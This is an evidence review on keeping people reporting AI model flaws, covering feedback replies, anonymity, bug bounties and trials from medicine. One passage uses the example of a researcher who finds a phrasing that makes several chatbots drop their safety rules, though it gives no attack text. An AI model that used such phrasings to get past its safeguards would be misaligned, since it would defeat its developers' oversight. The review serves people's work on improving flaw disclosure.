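# Keeping people reporting AI model failures: evidence on feedback, immunity, anonymity and pay

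## What voluntary failure reporting is and how reporters are lost

Voluntary failure reporting means telling an organisation about something that went wrong when no rule or job requires it. Pilots, train drivers and hospital staff do it, and so do independent researchers who find security holes in other people's software. In artificial intelligence (AI), what they report is usually called a flaw, meaning any behaviour or condition of a system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or conduct, whether or not harm has followed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. It argues that developers need outside reports because they cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a model in settings nobody considered during development.

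Voluntary reporters are free to stop, and many programs receive a lot of reports at launch but few later. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tracked 35 public programs that pay for software bugs and found that most discoveries came within weeks of launch. After that, the rate fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the program's age, so a program ten times as old received about 40% as many discoveries per week. Not all programs followed this curve; the rate for Twitter's stayed nearly constant. The decline occurred partly because each further bug was harder to find, and partly because researchers left for newly launched programs, even though later bugs paid more on average.

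A fall in reports is weak evidence that a product has become safer, because failures can continue without being reported. US hospitals have run incident reporting systems since the 1960s, yet *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) cites research at 11 Massachusetts hospitals that found preventable adverse events in 7% of stays. According to the paper, staff also underreport the higher-risk incidents.

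Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI model have three main ways to tell its developer. One is a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Bounties usually pay more for more severe flaws, and only to the first person who reports each one. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all launched new bounties in the last several years (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*).

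A feedback button is a control inside the product, such as thumbs up, thumbs down or "report", that lets a user judge a response. Clicking it takes a few seconds, and the user does not need to know what kind of flaw they found or who at the company should hear about it.

External red-teaming is organised testing in which people outside the developer try to make a system fail. An organiser recruits the testers and sets the scope and dates. Testers under contract must report their findings while the contract runs, so the voluntary step for them is agreeing to take part again.

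### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds a phrasing that makes a chatbot drop its safety rules, and the same phrasing works on chatbots from two other companies. Before she can report it, she has to recognise it as a flaw. Many people will take an odd answer for a quirk or their own mistake, so they are lost as reporters before anyone can count them. Even nurses, who file most hospital reports and see reporting as part of their profession, are often unsure which events to report, according to Seferian and colleagues.

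Next she needs a channel for reporting the failure. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI flaw researchers did not know about existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them under its bounty, and directs content violations to separate channels. Some people give up and post the flaw on social media. Ordinary users probably find reporting harder than researchers do. The closest comparison in medicine is with patients, whom nobody employs or trains to report. In *PReSaFe*, a model of what helps and hinders patients in giving feedback on safety, a key condition is an explicit and simple opportunity to give it.

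Our researcher then has to fill in a form. Across the 12 systems in the survey, forms range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's bounty program, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of AI incidents from any developer's systems. The researcher has to fill in several of them, because receivers do not by default pass a report on to other companies whose models have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues think this burden likely reduces reporting. This is plausible, but they based it on comparing forms and consulting 49 experts, and did not count how many people gave up partway through a form.

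After someone files a report, the receiver should acknowledge it and then triage it, which means first checking whether it is valid and new, how severe the problem is, and who should own it. At Google, security engineers rate the quality of the report and the severity and impact of the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues write that most reports do not lead to any product bug, and that the engineers merge others as duplicates of known problems. Most reports are therefore turned down, so the way a company words its refusals probably affects more reporters than its payments do.

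Some reports never reach a decision. *Acting between guidelines and reality*, an interview study, describes hospital managers who wanted to give written feedback to every employee who filed a report, but received too many and left the "minor" ones unattended. An employee who hears nothing back can't tell whether someone read and rejected the report or never read it.

If the developer accepts the report, it may change a filter, retrain the model or decide not to fix the problem, and any of these can take so long that the researcher loses interest. She may also stop reporting if the company doesn't reply or its reply explains nothing, if she gets less payment or credit than she expected, if someone else reported the flaw first, or if the company won't let her publish what she found. Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of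 the Bug Bounty* (2023) describes participants as uncertain about their findings and rewards, and often disappointed by how programs respond.

People who drop out before filing leave no trace in the receiver's records. If the receiver has reporters' names, it can spot those who drop out after filing, because their names stop appearing.

### What a reporter can hear back

People often confuse confidential reports with anonymous ones. The receiver of a confidential report knows who sent it but withholds the name from others, while an anonymous report hides the sender's identity even from the receiver. A system can combine the two. In England's national database of hospital incidents, hospitals usually know who filed a report, but the national copy carries no name, according to *NRLS Research and Development*, a review of the database by NIHR Imperial PSTRC, a patient-safety centre at Imperial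 College London.

Anonymity protects reporters best, but it means nobody can ask them follow-up questions, pay them or tell them what came of their report, unless the system gives them a code to check back with. Aviation's reporting programs settled on confidential reports partly for this reason. Of the 12 AI systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, three allow anonymous reporting.

Feedback closure means telling the reporter what happened to the report (received, judged, fixed or declined) and why. Organisations use the word "feedback" for several different things. An acknowledgement confirms that the report arrived and may name the person handling it. An individual outcome is the receiver's decision on that particular report. Published lessons, such as newsletters and safety bulletins, go to everyone and draw on many reports. Visible change means people can see that the faulty equipment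 or procedure is gone.

Organisations broadcast feedback more often than they reply to individual reporters. Among 23 hospital reporting programs with published accounts of their feedback as of 2009, over 90% put out newsletters or similar bulletins, while 39% told the original reporter about the outcome or progress of the case. The typical hospital may well have done worse, since the sample included only programs whose feedback had been described in print.

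Newsletters do not seem to make up for a lack of feedback on individual reports. In *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, a nurse said the newsletter, "Closing the Loop", was "very general" and not specific about staff's own reports. In *Identifying barriers and benefits of patient safety event reporting toward user-centered design*, ten of 16 respondents had received no feedback on their own cases or could not remember any. They had mostly expected modest feedback, such as whether the manager had the report, who was reviewing it and what action followed.

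The study of the two divisions also describes fixing the problem as the best possible feedback. Health workers' complaints are consistent with this. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, they made 65 separate remarks about what goes wrong after filing, of which 19 were about reports rarely leading to concrete change and 12 were about reporters hearing nothing.

This is harder to apply to AI. A nurse can see that the faulty pump has left the ward. Someone who reported a chatbot's answer can try the same prompt again, but outputs vary between attempts, and a better answer doesn't show whether anybody read the report. AI developers will often have to tell people that their reports led to a change.

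### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports is the figure most programs have readily available, but it is a poor guide both to safety and to how well the program is working. It reflects a mix of how much people use the product, how often it fails, how willing people are to report, and how good the reports are.

The number of reports can fall even when the number of failures doesn't, because users have become less willing to report. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a month, with one failure per thousand. If users report a tenth of those 1,000 failures, the developer gets 100 reports. The next month, use doubles and the failure rate halves, so there are again 1,000 failures, but users report only one in twenty and the developer gets 50 reports. A developer who sees only the reports could conclude that the number of failures had halved.

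Hospital data from England show how much staff's willingness to report can affect the number of reports. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found 66,931 reports from acute hospitals for 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. They attributed the rise to official emphasis on safety and to staff's willingness to report. Across hospitals, reporting rates were not significantly associated with mortality, patient satisfaction, or even the share of staff who had seen an incident in the last month (a correlation of 0.09). Rates were higher where staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting (0.26), kept them informed about incidents (0.23) and told them about changes made as a result (0.20), and lower where staff said that it punished the people involved (−0.18). These weak survey correlations cannot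 establish that feedback causes reporting, but they are enough to rule out reading a high count as a sign of a dangerous hospital.

Reports vary in quality as well as number. Seferian and colleagues cite studies in which 32% to 65% of hospital reports gave any usable insight into causes. In the English database, some entries consist of only the word "fall", and staff have spelled *clostridium difficile* in 371 ways.

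Four other measures say more about whether a program is keeping its reporters:

- The repeat rate is the share of reporters who report again within a stated period. It needs a fixed window for each group of newcomers, since people who joined last week have not yet had time to return. It also understates goodwill, because someone who never met a second flaw has not quit.
- Active reporters are the distinct people who filed at least one report in a given month.
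- The valid share is the proportion of reports that survive triage. A bounty has to state how it counts duplicates, which are correct but unpaid.
- Time to reply runs from filing to the first answer with any substance, so an automatic receipt does not count. An average over answered reports flatters a program that ignores the rest, and the share still unanswered after, say, 30 days belongs beside it.

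The operators of a fully anonymous channel cannot calculate the repeat rate or count active reporters, because they cannot tell whether two reports came from the same person.

### Recruiting reporters or keeping them

A small model shows why the repeat rate deserves attention. Let N people file their first report each month, and let r be the probability that someone active this month is active again next month. If A is the number of active reporters, next month's number is N + rA. It stops changing when A = N + rA, which gives

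A = N / (1 − r).

Each newcomer stays active for an average of 1/(1 − r) months. Once recruitment stops, the pool is multiplied by r every month, and the last column below shows what remains of it after six months.

| Newcomers a month (N) | Return probability (r) | Steady active reporters | Six months after recruitment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | about 30 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 | about 60 |
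| 1,000 | 0.8 | 5,000 | about 1,300 |

Doubling recruitment at r = 0.5 gives 4,000 active reporters, while raising r to 0.8 with no extra recruitment gives 5,000. The difference is much larger once the launch publicity fades, because a program with r = 0.5 loses nearly all its reporters within half a year, however many it attracted. But better retention takes longer to show its full effect. Starting from no reporters, a program with r = 0.5 gets within 10% of its steady level in four months, while one with r = 0.8 takes eleven. The model also leaves out how difficult each change is, and raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 may be far harder than doubling recruitment.

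It assumes that N stays constant, that people who leave do not return, that flaws do not run out, and that r is the same for everyone and in every month. The last assumption is false, because a few people return many times and most hardly return at all. Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, assembled the public records of 2,504 people in 82 bounty programs. About 60% had earned only one bounty, and the top fifth had earned 64% of all bounties. If everyone had the same 40% chance of earning another bounty after each one, the top fifth would have earned only about 40% of the total. Some of the one-time contributors had no doubt just arrived when the count ended, and the records leave out unpaid reports, but the gap is too wide for these to explain fully.

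Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 monthly newcomers have a return probability of r = 0.4 and the other 100 have r = 0.95. The 900 sustain 1,500 active reporters and the 100 sustain 2,000, for a total of 3,500. Putting the newcomers' average return probability, 0.455, into the formula would give only about 1,835. Each persistent newcomer stays active for 20 months on average, compared with fewer than two for the others, so a program that drives one of them away loses as much reporting time as it would by losing twelve of the others.

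## Why someone reports a second time: models of the decision

The return probability r measures how many reporters come back, but it doesn't explain why they do. Writing the decision as a sum helps to keep the possible reasons apart. Suppose a person reports when

(chance the report changes something × value of that change) + expected payment + recognition > time cost + (chance of punishment × loss).

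This is a way to organise the factors, not a finding. Few people do such arithmetic, and the terms can affect each other. All the quantities reflect the reporter's perceptions, which may be far from the truth.

*The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* contains the nearest published model. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto studied people who reported potholes and broken streetlights through the British website FixMyStreet. They adapted a model of voting that had largely failed to predict turnout, because it implies that even a little effort should keep people at home when one vote almost never decides an election. A pothole report takes a few minutes and can succeed on its own. The benefit of a repair and the effort of reporting also stay much the same from one report to the next, so experience mainly changes the perceived chance of success. An AI flaw report can also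 succeed on its own, but the reporter gains less from the fix than someone who drives over the pothole every day.

Each measure that a developer might take works mainly on one or two of the terms:

| Measure | Term it moves |
|---|---|
| Feedback closure, visible fixes | Perceived chance of change |
| Telling reporters how many users a fix protects | Value of the change |
| Bug bounty | Expected payment |
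| Public credit, leaderboards | Recognition |
| Short forms, one channel for several developers | Time cost |
| Confidentiality, anonymity | Chance of punishment |
| Immunity, safe harbor | Chance of punishment, and the size of the loss |

A measure changes behaviour only among people near the threshold for reporting again. A researcher who expects $10,000 may put up with a company that never explains its decisions. Someone who reports for free, with no prospect of credit, is motivated only by the first term. Silence should therefore drive away more unpaid reporters than paid ones.

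### How silence ends reporting

Take a reporter who expects no payment, credit or punishment. She values action on her report at 10, and reporting costs her 3.5, so she reports as long as she thinks the chance of action is above 0.35. She starts with a belief of Beta(2,2), a standard way to write an uncertain estimate of a probability. It is as if she had already seen two successes and two failures, which gives a mean of 2/4, or 0.5. Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. If she counts every unanswered report as a failure, this happens:

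| Unanswered reports so far | Belief | Mean | Expected value | Reports again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 1 | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 2 | Beta(2,4) | 0.33 | 3.3 | No |

The reporter stops after two unanswered reports, even if the developer fixed both flaws. Early replies matter most, because three visible fixes at the start would have raised her estimate to 5/7 (0.71), and she would then have stopped only after eight unanswered reports in a row.

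The result depends on how she interprets silence. If she suspects that developers often fix things without saying so, and counts each silence as half a failure, she sends four reports before stopping. The result also depends on her thinking only about the next report. Someone more patient might send a third report just to find out whether the developer ever responds.

Once she stops reporting, she gets no new evidence, so her estimate stays at 0.33 even if the developer starts answering everybody the following week. Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, describe the same problem in Kampala, Uganda, where the city wanted residents to report uncollected rubbish. People who expect nothing don't report, so the city lacks the information it needs to improve, and residents never see a reason to change their minds.

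They argue that getting out of the trap takes both a reply and an improvement. People may not believe a reply without an improvement, and they may not connect an unexplained improvement with their own report. They also warn that news about other people's reports could lead residents to leave the reporting to others. This is another reason to doubt that newsletters can replace individual replies.

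An unexplained refusal lowers her estimate as much as silence does. Giving a reason can keep her reporting. For example, if the developer says that it handles offensive content elsewhere but wants more reports of prompt attacks, she can stop reporting offensive content and keep reporting prompt attacks.

### What anonymity costs

Suppose the same reporter sees a 10% chance of a loss worth 20 to her, such as a lawsuit. The total burden of reporting rises from 3.5 to 5.5, which is more than the 5 she expects to gain, so she never files a first report. An anonymous channel removes the risk, so she files it. But if the channel cannot carry replies, she hears nothing and stops after two reports. If a confidential channel cut the risk to 1%, she would also file the first report, and the developer could answer it.

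In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), fear of retaliation discouraged people from reporting in over 40% of cases, and 57% to 67% of whistleblowers suffered it. These rates are probably lower for outsiders who report flaws, because whistleblowers are usually insiders with a job to lose.

An anonymous reporter gives up public credit as well as replies and payment. Anonymity can also lower the actual chance of a fix, because chatbot failures often depend on settings or earlier turns in the conversation, and a developer who cannot reproduce the failure or ask the reporter about it may close the report.

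Three designs recover part of what anonymity loses. One is a case number, a random code the system gives the reporter at filing. She can use it later to read the decision and answer questions without leaving an address. She has to remember to come back, so replies will mostly reach people who were already keen.

A pseudonym is a lasting account under an invented name. The developer can write to the person behind it, credit the pseudonym in public and see whether they report again. But the account links all their reports, so one slip can expose them as the source of every one.

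The third design puts an intermediary between the reporter and the recipient. The whistleblower study recommends sending tips through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. In the first Kampala experiment, the researchers promised residents that the city would receive their reports anonymously, but could still text the residents and enter them in a weekly lottery for about $10 of phone credit.

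AI reports pose a particular risk to anonymity because a pasted conversation can identify its author. A developer that keeps logs could search them for the prompt and find the account, so anonymous reporting requires the developer to promise not to do this.

### Bounties as a race

A bounty adds an expected payment to the sum, but that payment can be far less than the posted amount. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models bounties in which the prize for each bug goes at random to one of the people who found it. If n people search and each finds the bug with probability q, each person's chance of the prize is (1 − (1 − q)^n)/n. With q = 0.2, a lone searcher has a 20% chance. With ten searchers, each has about a 9% chance, and with fifty, each has a 2% chance, so a $1,000 bounty is worth an expected $20 to each of the fifty.

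Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, add criminals to the race. A company first chooses its release date and its bounties for severe and minor bugs. Experts, occasional finders and criminals then decide how hard to search, and only the first to find a bug gains anything. Experts can find severe bugs, which bring them both money and reputation. Occasional finders look only for minor bugs and earn only money. When experts concentrate on severe bugs, each one's effort is

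K(b + s) / (c(n + m)),

where K is the chance that a severe bug remains, b is the bounty, s is the value of the reputation gained, c is the cost of effort, and n and m are the numbers of experts and criminals. Doubling the number of searchers halves each one's effort unless the reward doubles too.

Reputation can partly replace cash. In the model, each extra dollar's worth of recognition lowers the company's optimal bounty by 50 cents. For this to work, other people have to see the recognition. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, pooled studies of unpaid and paid contributors to shared projects. The desire for reputation correlated with effort on platforms that display points, ranks or badges (0.35) but not on platforms without them (0.00), though the second figure is based on only three samples.

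Longpre and colleagues cite Gal-Or and colleagues for the statement that bounties "demonstrably" improve security. That result is mathematical and holds only under the model's assumptions. The model's game is also played only once, so no player learns from losing. In a real program, someone who finds a valid flaw but loses the race will probably think she is less likely to be paid next time, much as someone who gets no reply thinks she is less likely to be heard.

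The basic model also fixes the number of experts. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lets them leave when the expected gain no longer justifies meeting the requirements for taking part, such as producing a working proof, paying a deposit or passing an identity check. In its main numerical example, stricter requirements shrink the pool from about 26 experts to 9. Those who remain search harder, but total search effort falls. The criminals file no reports, so they don't face these requirements. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest how rules meant to stop junk reports can also drive away skilled reporters.

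People may also stop reporting because the next bug is harder to find, even if nothing has disappointed them. In the model that Maillart and colleagues use, the chance of another discovery is multiplied by a constant factor β after each find. If β is 0.7, the chance drops to about a third of its starting value after three finds, so the next report takes far more work.

### When payment displaces goodwill

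In the models so far, payment only adds to the other reasons for reporting. Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), a book on blood donation, that payment can weaken those other reasons, and that paying donors might reduce the supply of blood.

*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) summarises early experimental support from the psychologist Edward Deci. In 1971, Deci gave students a puzzle in three sessions and paid one group for solving it in the second session. In the third session, when nobody was paid, that group spent less time on the puzzle than the others did. Later experiments found this effect only when people expected the reward and it depended on their performance, while praise increased their interest.

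Gneezy and Rustichini tested how the size of a payment affects performance. They gave 160 students in Haifa a fee for turning up and 50 questions from a kind of IQ test. Four groups of 40 earned either nothing more or 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. The group on 0.1 shekels did worse than the unpaid group, although among the paid groups more money brought better results. In the decision model, introducing pay may remove a roughly fixed amount of goodwill, which only a large payment makes up for. Another 53 students had to choose between paying someone 0.1 shekels and paying nothing, and most failed to foresee that the small payment would lower performance. Managers of reporting programs could easily make the same mistake.

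Psychologists and economists differ on why pay can weaken people's motivation to do good. Deci argued that people who get a reward come to see it as their reason for acting. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, stress reputation, because observers can no longer tell whether someone who is paid for a good deed is generous or greedy. Ariely, Bracha and Meier, in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, found experimental support for this and concluded that pay is more likely to backfire when the deed is public.

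Mellström and Johannesson tested Titmuss's claim directly in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, with 262 Swedish students. Without payment, 43% agreed to a health check to become donors, compared with 33% when offered about $7 and 44% when they could give the $7 to charity. These differences were not statistically significant. Among women, the shares were 52%, 30% and 53%, a significant difference, while among men pay made no clear difference. The researchers had not planned the comparison by sex, so it is weak evidence for Titmuss.

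Larger studies of real donors mostly contradict him. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes a review by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim in which 18 of 19 kinds of reward increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer offered lottery tickets to previous donors in a trial with more than 10,000 people. Donations rose, especially among the less motivated, and did not fall afterwards. But Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) describes donors who became less likely to give again after a surprise gift card, though surprise rewards had done no harm in the psychologists' experiments.

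Pay therefore seems most likely to displace goodwill when the amount is trivial, others can see it, and the person was acting out of generosity. A few cents for each press of a feedback button fits that description better than a bounty of several thousand dollars. Letting reporters give the money to charity is an easy precaution. The blood donation results apply only partly to reporting, because one donation is much like another, while paid reporters can send more reports and take less care over each.

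### Telling the explanations apart

These accounts make different predictions, and a developer that can recognise its returning reporters could test most of them.

- If silence drives people away, the gap between those who hear back and those who don't should widen over time, as Buntaine and colleagues predict, because the two groups' beliefs drift apart. Good news should also bring some people back. A developer could choose half of its lapsed reporters at random and tell them which of their old flaws it has fixed.
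- If flaws have just become harder to find, that news will do little. Lapsed reporters will return when a new model comes out, and in the meantime they will report to other companies.
- If losing the race is the problem, people whose valid reports turn out to be duplicates should quit more often than people who were paid for similar ones. When two reports of the same flaw arrive within hours of each other, luck largely decides who was first, so comparing such pairs comes close to an experiment.
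- If pay displaces goodwill, people who reported for free before a bounty began should report less after it ends than they did at the start. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that contributors who were paid or valued money enjoyed the work slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), but firms may simply hire enthusiasts, so they recommend following the same people before and after pay begins. The drop would also have to last. In *Rewarding Altruism?*, a field experiment with nearly 100,000 people, donations dipped briefly after a reward ended because donors had changed the timing of their visits.
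- If some people were never going to report twice, replies assigned at random will not change what they do. Ordinary records could still make replies look effective, because careful people write reports that are easier to act on and may also be more persistent. Sjoberg and colleagues tried to allow for this by checking whether the first report included a photo, and they do not claim to have measured cause and effect.

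## Controlled trials of feedback, reminders and payment

A controlled trial can show whether replies bring reporters back, which ordinary records cannot. Researchers treat people or their workplaces differently and compare what they report afterwards. The best such trials concern suspected side effects of medicines, which doctors, nurses and pharmacists report to regional or national centres.

Side-effect reporting suits trials partly because it has so much room for improvement. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* (Kronenfeld, Gamsu and colleagues, 2019) cites a median estimate that 94% of side effects go unreported. Reports are also easy to count because they go to central databases, where staff grade them by seriousness and novelty. Organisers can also write to some clinics and not others without harming any patient.

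Doctors are sometimes required to report adverse drug reactions. Swedish rules oblige doctors, dentists and nurses to report serious or unexpected reactions, yet 84 of the 151 clinics followed in *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* (Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt, 2011) sent no report in 2008. Israeli doctors must report severe reactions, but the children's division that Kronenfeld and colleagues studied had sent no reports in a year. In practice, most doctors decide for themselves whether to report, much as people who find AI flaws do. But doctors have a professional duty to their patients, and they see so many patients that they will soon encounter another side effect.

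### A fuller reply to doctors who report

Most of the trials count all reports from a clinic or region, so they cannot separate new reporters from returning ones. One trial, in western Sweden, measured repeat reporting. From January to March 2006, researchers took doctors who had just reported a side effect and randomised them by workplace address. One group of 66 doctors got the usual reply, and the other 49 doctors got the same reply plus information about the drug from the regional drug information centre.

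The researchers looked for further reports from the same doctors over the following six months. Of those who got the fuller reply, 39% reported more than once, compared with 22% of those who got the usual one (P = 0.039; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in 100).

Both groups received a reply, so the trial compares two kinds of reply and does not test the effect of getting none. The extra text told doctors more about the drug but nothing more about what became of their report, so it was not feedback closure in the strict sense. In the decision model, it counts as a small direct benefit, because a doctor can use the information with the next patient. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to explain why the model failed or how to avoid the failure.

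Doctors did not seem to like the fuller reply much better. Two weeks after a reply arrived, they rated the amount of information at 4.1 on a six-point scale for the fuller version and 3.6 for the usual one, but their ratings of quality and overall impression did not differ detectably. Of those who answered, 70% said that the content of a reply could affect their willingness to report. A developer who judged replies only by satisfaction scores might have dropped the fuller version, even though it brought more people back.

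The finding rests on only about 33 doctors who reported again, 19 of them behind the 39% figure and 14 or 15 behind the 22%. An ordinary chi-squared test using 19 and 14 reproduces the published P-value, but one more returning doctor in the standard group would have raised it to 0.06. The data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

Randomising by workplace keeps colleagues from comparing different letters, but it also gives weaker evidence than 115 independent doctors would. Doctors at one address share patients and habits, and sometimes a boss who cares about side effects. The published P-value matches a test that treats all 115 as independent. If each address had contributed two doctors, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, P would again be about 0.06.

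Johansson and colleagues, who worked in the same region, cite this trial as a reason to think that detailed replies may raise reporting more than letters do. That is reasonable, but a developer should not count on a gain of 17 points. A repeat trial would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and any busy AI reporting channel could supply that many. A developer that already leaves many reports unanswered could also add the missing comparison with no reply, by choosing at random which reports to answer.

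### Lottery tickets and larger rewards

Another Swedish study, published in 2006, tested a very small payment. The researchers wrote to every physician in two counties to explain the purpose of reporting side effects. In one county's letters, they also offered two lottery tickets, along with the usual personal reply, to anyone who reported over a six-month period. That county sent 57 reports, 59% more than in the same months of the previous year. The other county sent 49, about as many as before.

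A comparison of two counties is weak evidence, however many doctors work in them. Only one county got the tickets, so any other change there that year, such as a hospital hiring an enthusiastic pharmacologist, could look like an effect of the tickets. The 59% increase also implies that the county had sent only about 36 reports a year earlier, compared with about 49 in the other, and an unusually low count tends to rise even without an intervention. Relative to the control county, reports in the ticket county grew by a factor of 1.6. Even if every report were independent of the others, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.9 to 2.8, so the tickets may have had no effect.

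In a questionnaire to all physicians in the ticket county, 80% of those who answered did not believe that a small bonus would be a useful way to raise reporting. The increase was only about 21 reports, and a couple of dozen doctors could have sent them all. The 80% may therefore have been right that a bonus would not change their own reporting, even though the county's total rose. So the survey does not necessarily show that they misjudged the effect of a small payment, as most people did in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment. Developers who ask users whether a reward would make them report more face the same difficulty, because the few who would respond to one barely affect the average answer.

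The tickets did not obviously attract trivial reports. Serious reactions made up 40% of doctors' reports in the ticket county and 32% in the control county, though with so few reports this difference could easily be chance.

Evidence on larger rewards is no firmer. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed the field for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They excluded the lottery study and included three hospital schemes:

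- A Chinese hospital paid doctors a bonus of 1% of salary for reporting, and fined them twice that amount for failing to.
- Doctors in Spain got a similar bonus, together with two educational meetings a year and reminder cards.
- In Riyadh, the hospital pharmacist with the most reports, if good at the rest of the job too, could become employee of the month. This brought a day's leave and a better chance at an extra month's salary.

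Reports in Riyadh rose to about seven times the expected number after a year. The pooled estimate for the other two schemes was 4.3 times, but its interval of 0.3 to 57 includes both a large fall and a very large rise. None of the three schemes had a comparison hospital, and the Spanish scheme combined money with teaching.

All of these schemes are also a poor guide to how researchers respond to bug bounties, because they reward different things. The Swedish tickets, for example, went to anyone who reported, whether or not they were first.

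### Letters to 151 clinics

Letters are much cheaper than lectures or bonuses. Johansson and colleagues randomised all 151 primary care clinics in their region, 77 to receive letters and 74 to receive none. Three times during 2008, they sent each of the 77 clinics a one-page letter for its doctors and nurses that described a recent case and explained what to report and how. The letters resemble the newsletters that hospitals use as general feedback.

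The letters did not clearly increase the number of reports. Clinics that received letters sent 79 reports and the others sent 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). One clinic sent 20 of the 79. Excluding that clinic, the averages would be 0.78 reports per clinic with letters and 0.70 without.

The researchers also counted "high quality" reports, meaning those that Swedish rules required: serious reactions, unexpected ones, and all but the common reactions to new drugs. The gap was proportionally wider for these reports, with 37 from the clinics that got letters and 15 from the rest (P = 0.048). So 22 of the 27 extra reports were of the kind the authorities most wanted. Telling people which reports are useful might therefore improve the quality of reports even if it does not increase their number.

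The comparison with the year before weakens this result. In 2007, before any letters went out, the same two groups had sent 30 and 19 such reports. The first group therefore rose by seven and the second fell by four, a much smaller difference than 37 against 15. "High quality" described the kind of reaction reported, not how well the report was written.

The trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect on the total. The researchers estimated a 17% chance of detecting a true difference of the size they observed. Many letters probably never reached the intended staff, because they went through each clinic's secretary. Among staff who answered a questionnaire, only 29% in the letter group remembered receiving a letter, as did 19% in the group that was supposed to get none. Some staff worked at more than one clinic, and others may have been thinking of different mail. An earlier trial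 of e-mails in the same region also found no apparent effect.

An AI company can check whether a message reached someone's screen. It can also write only to people who have reported before, whereas the Swedish letters were not limited to past reporters. The part of those letters worth copying is the content: a recent example and a plain statement of which reports are wanted. A developer could vary this content at random to see whether the share of valid reports changes.

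### Changing the whole reporting system

A trial in South Australian hospitals tried to remove several obstacles to reporting at once. It compared ten units that got a package of changes with ten that did not, over 40 weeks from mid-2003. Staff in the first group got training, a one-page form instead of a three-page one, and a free telephone line open day and night. They could report anonymously. Reports went first to a patient safety manager, because some nurses feared their own managers would use reports against them. Staff also got newsletters and group sessions about past incidents.

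Compared with the control units, wards gained about 60 reports per 10,000 occupied bed-days, and emergency departments gained about 40 per 10,000 visits. Intensive care units showed no improvement, and the organisers could not reach all of the roughly 240 staff there with training and feedback.

The trial cannot show which of the changes mattered, but staff clearly preferred the short paper form. They sent 1,005 reports on it, 264 by telephone and six through an online option in one intensive care unit. Paper was the familiar medium in 2003, so the preference for it will not carry over to people who use chatbots, though the preference for a shorter form probably will.

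The organisers gave reporters individual feedback only in the most severe cases, about 12% of the total, and discussed the rest in groups. Doctors in the three units that held at least three feedback sessions for them sent more reports than doctors in the other seven units combined. Feedback may have increased reporting, or it may equally be that doctors who attend meetings about incidents are also more likely to report them. In the regional hospitals, for instance, the organisers tried repeatedly to hold sessions but managed only two.

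Reports from the medical and surgical control units also doubled during the trial. Staff moved between units, and the state was running other safety training at the time. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the package with that increase too. This is a good reason to distrust studies that compare a program only with its own past. The control group was also imperfect, because the researchers could not recruit enough city units to assign them at random and matched them by type instead.

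Later trials have focused more on feedback. Hutchinson, Sales and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of an audit with feedback knowledge translation intervention*, planned a trial of feedback on the reporting of medication errors, and wrote that nobody yet knew which aspects of such feedback work best. Seferian and colleagues have randomised 20 nursing units in Los Angeles to their SAFE Loop or to usual care. Nurses in the SAFE Loop choose one type of medication error to watch for, learn to describe it well, and hear what caused it and what the hospital plans to do. This is much closer to feedback closure than the Swedish drug information was, but the SAFE Loop also includes training and reminders, so even a clear success would not show how much of the effect came from feedback.

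### How long the effects last

A program may triple reports for a month without keeping people reporting after that, so long follow-up matters. The trials with the longest follow-up tested teaching. Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues randomised groups of hospitals and their outpatient centres in northern Portugal (*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 2006). Between March and July 2004, doctors in the chosen groups heard an hour-long presentation at a weekly staff meeting and received a reminder card and a report form.

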